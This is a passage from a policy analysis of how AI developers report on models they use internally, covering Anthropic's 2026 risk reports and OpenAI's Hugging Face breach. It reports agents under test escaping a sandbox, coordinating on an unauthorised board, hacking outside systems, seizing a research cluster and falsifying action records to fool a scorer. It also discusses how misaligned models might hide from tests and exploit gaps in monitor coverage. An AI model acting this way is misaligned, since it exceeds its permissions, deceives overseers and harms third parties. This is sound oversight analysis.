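| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; how the company has tried to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Outside experts can find weaknesses | May help attackers or a misaligned model evade safeguards |
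| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff can raise concerns | Shows whether the company has prepared for the main threats | Embarrassment; may discourage self-scrutiny |

To address these drawbacks, the paper generally proposes publishing summaries and keeping the details for regulators and trusted outsiders. That seems right for information about usage, because companies already publish some of it. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself. Another sentence or two about the kinds of work agents do would reveal little that competitors couldn't guess.

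A company can publicly describe how it trains a model to behave well without creating an obvious weakness, but revealing exactly how a monitor works would help anyone trying to get past it. Figures on computing power are even harder to disclose, because if one developer reveals that it has moved a large share to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. The disclosure could then speed up the shift it was meant to track. Charnock and colleagues propose giving such figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. Companies could still publish rougher measures of the same trend. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that staff found themselves on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview.

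Confidentiality does less to reduce the drawbacks of governance disclosures. If a company must report whatever weaknesses it finds in its own procedures, even privately, it has a reason not to look very hard. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that developers benefit from finding weaknesses early and that the law already requires some of this disclosure. Neither point fully resolves the problem, because the law mostly requires companies to report weaknesses they have already found, and a rushed company may prefer not to look for them.

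For companies that won't answer every question, the paper picks four to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond to them
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last is probably the most valuable, since a faulty change to the training process can affect every later model. It is also a number, so a regulator could check whether it falls from one quarter to the next. Charnock and colleagues see little harm in disclosing it. They are more cautious about a possible future version that also tracks the defects reviewers find, because it could expose gaps in oversight, and they say it may belong in private reports. They did not estimate how much staff time all this would take, but they expect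 most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

The two proposals complement each other fairly well. A list of answers is easier to compare across companies than a safety case, but it can be complete and accurate without showing that the risk is acceptable. The safety case provides the argument that the risk is acceptable, and the answers help an outsider check that argument.

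### Compared with what?

A safety case needs a standard for "acceptably safe". Delaney and colleagues use marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. In their version, the developer argues that internal use is not meaningfully riskier than the AI systems and other tools already available to the public.

Judging whether one model is more dangerous than another is usually easier than estimating the total danger of either, because nobody has good data on how often AI causes catastrophes. The comparison also directs attention to whatever is different about internal use, such as missing filters or extra access. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), conventional risk management instead considers how severe and how likely a harm is, and distinguishes the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them.

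The baseline rises each time a developer releases a riskier model. Suppose that several developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten releases, the latest model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest one available at the start (1.1 to the tenth power), even though every developer followed its rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk. Percentages can mislead even when the baseline is fixed. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, the same 5% increase means far more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks, so developers should express added risk in absolute terms.

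*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly, when assessing marginal risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

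Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could make this judgement reliably. It would have to measure a rival's model and safeguards from outside, and developers already struggle to measure their own. Even if the rival's model is as dangerous, relaxing the company's own safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both.

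The comparison is weaker still for a model that acts on its own. A public chatbot that gives dangerous advice may make an internal model's advice less important, but it doesn't stop the internal model from sabotaging its successor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline in the usual sense. In these scenarios, the risks from different developers add up. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, nearly double the chance from one model alone.

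*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, attacks the whole concept on the grounds that a company can make any increase look acceptable by reaching it in smaller steps, and that ten developers who each add 1% a month add 10% between them. A commenter objected that the developers' risks can't always be added together. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being badly aligned. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%. A third raises it to 89.3%, a marginal increase of less than three percentage points.

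The arithmetic is right, and it strengthens the case against relying on marginal risk alone. In that example, every newcomer after the first two could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the world faced near-certain disaster. Marginal risk measures how much one company's decision changes the overall risk. It doesn't show whether the industry as a whole has become too dangerous, which is arguably what a state most needs to know.

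One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI (for example, one with only 2023 technology) from comparisons with the most dangerous models now available, and asks developers to state which they are using. Comparison with a fixed date would make the 2.6-fold rise obvious. Another remedy is to report absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Anthropic's policy requires its reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and requires approval from the board and an oversight trust if a marginal argument is a major part of a decision to go ahead. Delaney and colleagues' standard would be better with a similar rule. A safety case could still include a marginal comparison, provided it also estimated the total risk and named a baseline that stayed the same in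 every report.

### Reports tied to a release

A developer can report when it releases a model, at regular intervals, or when the risk changes. Reporting at release is the most convenient, since companies already prepare a system card then. But the report comes after the internal use it describes, and models that are never released go unreported. Charnock and colleagues add that it may miss internal work unrelated to the released model, such as research on future systems.

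Release deadlines also lead to worse assessments. Near a launch, the company has customers waiting and competitors to beat, and even a day's delay can be expensive. If a report has to be finished first, staff will finish it, even if that means cutting tests short or taking safety researchers away from more useful work. A release deadline does give the company a stronger incentive to report than most reporting rules do, because it can't sell the model until it has written something down, but this encourages staff to finish quickly more than to work carefully.

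Requiring a full report before the first internal use would close the gap in coverage, but it would probably make the rush worse. The company's researchers want to use a new model at once, when nobody yet knows much about how it behaves. A quick check at that stage may find little. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for example, missed the most concerning behaviour.

### Reports tied to the calendar

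A fixed schedule removes the pressure of a launch date. Safety teams can plan for it, and a regulator can easily see when a report is late. The state laws already make quarterly summaries the default. In a regular report, a company uses what it has learned about earlier models as evidence about the next one. This works if models improve gradually and today's safeguards are strong enough for the models the company expects to train over the next several months, but it works badly if progress suddenly accelerates.

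The schedule can also miss a model's whole period of internal use. Suppose reports come out every 13 weeks and a company uses a new model internally for six weeks before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before announcing it. If that period is equally likely to start at any point in the 13 weeks, it includes a reporting date only when it starts within the last six. The probability that it falls wholly between two reports is therefore

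1 − 6/13 = 7/13 ≈ 54%

With half-yearly reports, the chance that no reporting date falls within a six-week period of internal use is 1 − 6/26, or about 77%. It is also about 77% for quarterly reports and a three-week period, which is how long METR had access to GPT-5 before launch. The next report can still describe what happened, but by then the company has released the model or moved on to another. To guarantee that every six-week period included a reporting date, a developer would have to report every six weeks. Even then, a report on the second day of use would contain very little about how the model behaved.

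### Reports tied to a change in risk

Delaney and colleagues want developers to report when the risk changes, with the calendar as a backstop. They set this out as a decision tree with three questions:

1. **Is the system in scope?** It is if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released, for instance because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or comes from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A bug fix or one extra tool does not normally count.
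2. **Has something invalidated the last safety case?** This happens if means, motive or opportunity has increased, or after a serious and unforeseen incident. The developer then has 14 days to send the regulator an update, covering everything if the old case has largely failed and only the affected factors if part of it still holds. A developer with no safety case yet must write one.
3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer sends a quarterly report, even if it closely resembles the previous one.

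Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. A 14-day deadline counted from that date would have required a report by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Under Anthropic's present 30-day rule, the report would have been due on 26 March at the earliest, 12 days before the announcement. A report written after two weeks would have missed later incidents, but under the second question a serious surprise would prompt another update.

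The developer answers these questions itself, so a company under pressure can decide that a new model is only slightly more capable, or that an incident was foreseeable. Charnock and colleagues add that changes may be so frequent that companies rush the updates, which would bring back the problem with release deadlines. They propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and admit that someone still has to define "significant".

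The first question is also flawed because it uses the developer's own released models as the baseline. Each time the developer releases a more dangerous model, it can keep a more dangerous one in-house without a new report. Charnock and colleagues avoid this by covering any model that helps to train, test or secure other models, whether or not the public can also use it. Their proposal also requires the developer to report a new use of this kind even when the existing safety case already covers the risk. If the first question also covered such models, a developer would have to report on an agent that works on its training code even if customers can buy the same model.

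## The risk reports that developers publish

Anthropic publishes the most detailed risk reports of any developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires reports on a fixed schedule, plus extra reports on riskier models. The policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page (2026) on 2 December.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

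Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Each describes the company's models and safeguards as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model available to the public on that date. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic determines that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. Anthropic uses its own judgement to decide whether to cover an internal model with a smaller role, such as writing code for human researchers.

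Anthropic must describe how each model could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, and how well the safeguards work. It must then assess the risk that remains and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic has begun using a riskier internal model since its last report, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. It must also discuss notable departures from the safeguards described in the last report, and any safety goals it has missed since then.

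Colleagues criticise the specialists' draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether to approve the report. The board and the company's oversight trust normally receive it after that decision, so they can object, but the report doesn't need their approval.

Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. This gives the company some reason not to make misleading redactions, since many people could notice. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

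In its published risk reports, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that covers threats to human existence and global stability, without the numerical thresholds in state laws. It meets its legal duties, such as submitting confidential summaries to California, through separate documents. Because those summaries are confidential, the public can't check whether they match the published reports.

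### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the day its staff first got access to Claude Mythos Preview. The same version dropped the policy's central promise. GovAI explains that in 2023 the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

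Version 3 has two lists of safeguards instead. One contains measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. The other is more demanding and contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them, but says they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. This situation will probably be rare, because companies know little about their rivals' unreleased models.

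Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this gives outsiders much less assurance than a duty to pause would.

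The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter exempted Holden Karnofsky, a co-author of the company's first risk report, whose comments had seemed consistent. Another participant disputed this exemption because Karnofsky had written the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a critical statement with more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

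The collective action argument is a good reason not to promise to pause forever, whatever anyone else does, but a weaker reason to drop the promise before a collective action problem had arisen. Under the old policy, outsiders could check whether Anthropic had paused when its safeguards fell short, but now they must judge the quality of a long written argument.

### The August 2026 argument about misalignment

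Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a coverage date of 15 July. Its section on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model might neglect or sabotage safety research, plant weaknesses in code or training data for later models to exploit, escape from the company's computers, or run on them unnoticed. It might also undermine research at other developers or decisions in major governments.

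The argument distinguishes known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists, from two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic breaks down the risk from each kind in the same way:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

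*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a reader's analysis on LessWrong, matches the company's numbered claims to these factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
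| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by harm (Claim 4) | Low when multiplied by probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Most of these ratings depend on Claim 1, which isn't in the table. This claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The evidence comes from tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively.

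If Claim 1 is true, a failure to find misalignment is good evidence that there is none. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 5% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned. If tests would expose 95% of such models, a clean result reduces the probability to

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

If misaligned models can hide well enough that tests expose only 20% of them, the same clean result leaves

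(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

This is about 15 times higher. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities. Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. This may teach a model to write what graders like, which would make the reasoning less useful as evidence.

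**Known misalignment.** Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, has the most direct support because it concerns behaviour that staff have seen. Anthropic attributes that behaviour to models trying too hard to complete their tasks and has found no sign of a hidden aim, though it admits that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. When it published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They were some of the most relevant evidence for this claim, so the company should probably have waited for them or left the rating provisional.

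**Unknown misalignment.** Anthropic has four arguments for Claim 3, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice.
- The training of these particular models probably didn't produce it.
- The company's alignment assessment would probably have found it.

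Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" on the first and last grounds, and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Four moderate arguments can together support a conclusion of "very unlikely" if they are independent, but the first and last are not fully independent, because both assume that a misaligned model would have left signs. Anthropic also became less confident in its deliberate training experiments after the Hugging Face breach.

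For context-dependent misalignment, the arguments are similar but weaker, since tests are less likely to reproduce the conditions that trigger it. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. Mowshowitz considers these arguments thin and notes that the triggering condition could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it, which no ordinary test would reproduce.

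Claim 5 concerns the mitigation of known and context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would make many attempts, that monitors would cover many of them and flag at least one, and that staff would then be able to stop it. One monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, checks all outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools for most internal users. Another, based on Opus 4.8, checks a quarter of the potentially consequential steps from the most common coding tools. For other internal traffic that appears to use tools, the basic sampling rate is 0.2%.

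Suppose a model makes ten independent harmful attempts, and a monitor checks a quarter of them and recognises half of those it checks. The chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.875^10, or about 74%. If it checks only 0.2% of attempts, the chance is about 1%. The argument therefore works for ordinary coding agents, but much less well for a model that can find a thinly monitored route. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps, and that the monitoring can be disabled in simple ways. Mythos 5 and Model 2 didn't mention those weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones, which is mildly reassuring if they were trying to answer well.

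The company also has to sort through what the monitors flag. A second stage of filtering reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it discarded most of the genuine alarms. Researchers then review around 50 cases a week by hand. Mowshowitz doubts that staff would notice trouble promptly, because in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents before a retrospective review found the problem. Monitoring may differ outside testing, but this is still evidence against assuming that someone will notice.

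Claim 6 is more cautious. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that it has not detected. Even that seems too optimistic because, as Mowshowitz argues, misalignment that escaped every test would probably escape the safeguards too. The case for low risk from pervasive misalignment therefore depends almost entirely on the low probability that it exists, which in turn depends on Claim 1.

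**Threat modelling.** In Claim 7, Anthropic holds that it is enough to consider its eight routes to catastrophe. The main evidence is that its staff thought carefully and found no others that mattered. In Claim 8, it sets aside misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, because this would be hard to do unnoticed and few people would want a catastrophe. But a person could plant a flaw for a modest purpose and cause far more harm than they intended. Anthropic rates this risk as "low", so its total risk could hardly be "very low".

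Anthropic lists four limitations of the whole assessment. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, they may recognise tests more often, and context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find. Abilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as models grow. Most of these would undermine the tests, so more results from the same tests would not help much. Anthropic also had Claude review the section, and Claude raised the possibility that training had taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment.

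### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the misalignment risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which focused on Opus 4.6, gave almost the same rating. It also rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel types as low but with substantial uncertainty.

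When Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low" in August, it wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. It also retroactively revised February's rating for known types of weapons to "low" risk. The Next Web considered the weapons section, which disclosed the missing bioweapon filters, more serious than the misalignment rating that led most coverage.

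These changes are hard to interpret because Anthropic attaches no probabilities to its labels. On 25 June, the company corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, it rated the risk "low" in its new Risk Report. Readers can't tell whether the estimate had risen by 10% or tenfold.

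The definition of the threat also narrowed. In February, it included models that inadvertently raised the risk of catastrophe, for example through innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. The August analysis excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The rating rose even though it covered fewer kinds of failure, so the increase in risk under a constant definition may have been larger than the labels suggest. Mowshowitz thinks the exclusion is a mistake, because much of the harm in the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face breach was incidental.

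Anthropic added a formal review before internal use, which for Model 2 meant starting with limited use in places with better controls. But the review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among senior staff. Most of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model.

### How the thresholds changed

Before version 3, Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the main misalignment risks. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded in its policy updates (2026) that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, based partly on whether AI could compress two years of progress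 into one.

In April, version 3.1 specified that the threshold meant twice the progress in overall AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. But if the threshold had referred to productivity, the fourfold gain that staff reported with Mythos Preview would alone have suggested that the company had already crossed it.

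Under version 3.4, a model crosses it in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are advancing at twice the expected rate, and at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible, and further acceleration must seem likely.

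Anthropic illustrates the second test with a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

In August, Anthropic concluded that it had met neither condition. Part of the evidence came from CoBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. But according to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of its engineers thought AI might replace junior employees within several months, which is close to what the old threshold described. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)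 agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had crossed even the new threshold.

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons changed in May. The February version concerned moderately resourced groups making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new version covers models that could replace scarce human expertise, meaning that a well-resourced team could use them for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon now need only be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

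The lower level of harm makes the new threshold easier to cross, but the focus on expertise makes it narrower. For example, a model might help by speeding up many ordinary steps without replacing any specialist. Mowshowitz accepts this focus as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He also expects a developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's two revisions don't prove him right, since both made vague wording more precise. But the company was already using Mythos Preview when it made them, so readers can't treat either threshold as fixed in advance.

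### What other developers publish

Other leading developers mostly explain their approach to internal use in safety frameworks, and publish test results in system cards when they release a model. The table lists the main provisions on internal use in their 2025 frameworks, and the companies that joined METR's study of internal agents in early 2026.

| Developer | Published rules relevant to internal use | In METR's study? |
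|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluate significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier; add safeguards during development at the "Critical" level | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Review a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research | Yes |
| Meta | Limit access to a core research team at "high" risk; stop development at "critical" risk | Yes |
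| xAI | Set limits for deployment, including on how often a model lies in a standard test | No |
| Microsoft | Test for dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action | No |
| Leading Chinese developers | No common rule; Zhipu AI promised a framework at Seoul in 2024, while DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the sixteen original signatories | No |

These frameworks predate SB 53, which makes such rules public but keeps summaries of internal assessments confidential. Readers can therefore compare the companies' rules much more easily than their conclusions about particular internal models.

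Developers publish their conclusions on different scales. Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" describe a model's abilities, so the same model could be "High" on OpenAI's scale and "low" on Anthropic's. Their thresholds for automated research also differ, so two companies with the same acceleration could truthfully report different results. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of progress, while one test for "Critical" in OpenAI's 2025 framework was developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

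The evidence is also hard to compare. CoBench uses Anthropic's own past problems, so no other developer can reproduce the score. Anthropic's monitoring figures are difficult to judge alone, because 25% coverage may be unusually good or unusually poor for the industry. The companies' documents also differ in date and in how many models they cover. To compare two developers properly, a regulator would need the same figures from both, for the same date, covering their unreleased models as well.

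## Incident reports and the Hugging Face breach

An incident report describes something a model has done, and is due only after an event that fits the legal definition. Risk assessments estimate what a model might do, and large developers must send the states summaries of these assessments on a schedule, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Incident reports are useful partly because they test earlier assessments. A company that called a risk "low" has to explain why the harm later occurred. How often this happens depends on how an incident is defined. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems on their own initiative, and California officials decided that the break-in did not meet the definition.

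### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws use the same four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

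The first three categories all require actual harm. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until it led to death or bodily injury. Late amendments to California's SB 53 added the words "death or bodily injury" to the categories on weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A California State Senate press release for the bill gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning injury.

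New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's.

The report can be very short. The form SB 53 prescribes, in the text reproduced by AGORA, has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports, although they are unlikely to know what happens inside a developer.

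### How quickly developers must report

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule but allow only 72 hours for other incidents. The 72-hour period also starts earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's terms for New York and that legislators negotiated the stricter ones.

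The earlier start to the reporting period probably matters more than the shorter deadline. A company may need weeks to decide whether an agent really deceived it, and under California's wording it could argue that it has not discovered an incident until it decides.

The EU's Code of Practice sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for an initial report, depending on the incident's severity. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, the company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Its reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. All three states let developers amend an initial report but don't require them to. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission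 of wrongdoing. That may make companies less reluctant to send one.

### The breach, May to July 2026

The breach began with ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran it on several models with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

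| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI service, the first entry on an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agent activity caused an outage; OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing; agents set up a new message board |
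| 10–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 13–19 July | Agents turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained full control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI received its first warning about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so they treated the outage as a security problem to patch and missed what it showed about the agents. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board. The company admits that it passed on early warnings poorly and should have responded sooner to some of the signs.

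OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the breach itself, days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own tests.

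Hugging Face's disclosure also put pressure on OpenAI to disclose. By the time OpenAI traced the attack, the breach had been public for four days and Hugging Face was investigating. A company whose agents had broken in unnoticed would have been much freer to stay silent.

### The outside investigation and its limits

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the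 attack.

OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own networks. The investigators also agreed not to assess how OpenAI had investigated the breach or what it planned to change. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the result "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

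OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published analysis, except a high-level description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

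The investigators also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Such pressure is hard to avoid when access depends on the company's goodwill, and it is a good reason to give some investigators a legal right of entry. Still, OpenAI provided access that no state law would have required. It extended the original two-day visit after the investigators asked questions and pointed out gaps, and it gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

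### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Arnold and Llerena considered this question in July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. They quickly ruled out the first three categories because nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was limited. That left the fourth category, which applies only if an event satisfies every element of it.

The agents may have used deceptive techniques, since they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every means available, and that public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August analysis found that the agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. They succeeded at least once in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale. They did this because they wrongly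 believed an automated scorer would check how they had found their answers.

This makes the deception element much easier to establish. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer, not to subvert the company's "controls or monitoring". That argument seems weak, because a company's staff and monitors also read transcripts to find out what an agent has done.

The exclusion for evaluations is more disputed. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. ExploitGym instead measures whether a model can hack an assigned target. On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape that happened during a test. The activity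 in May would not qualify for the exclusion, because it took place during training runs.

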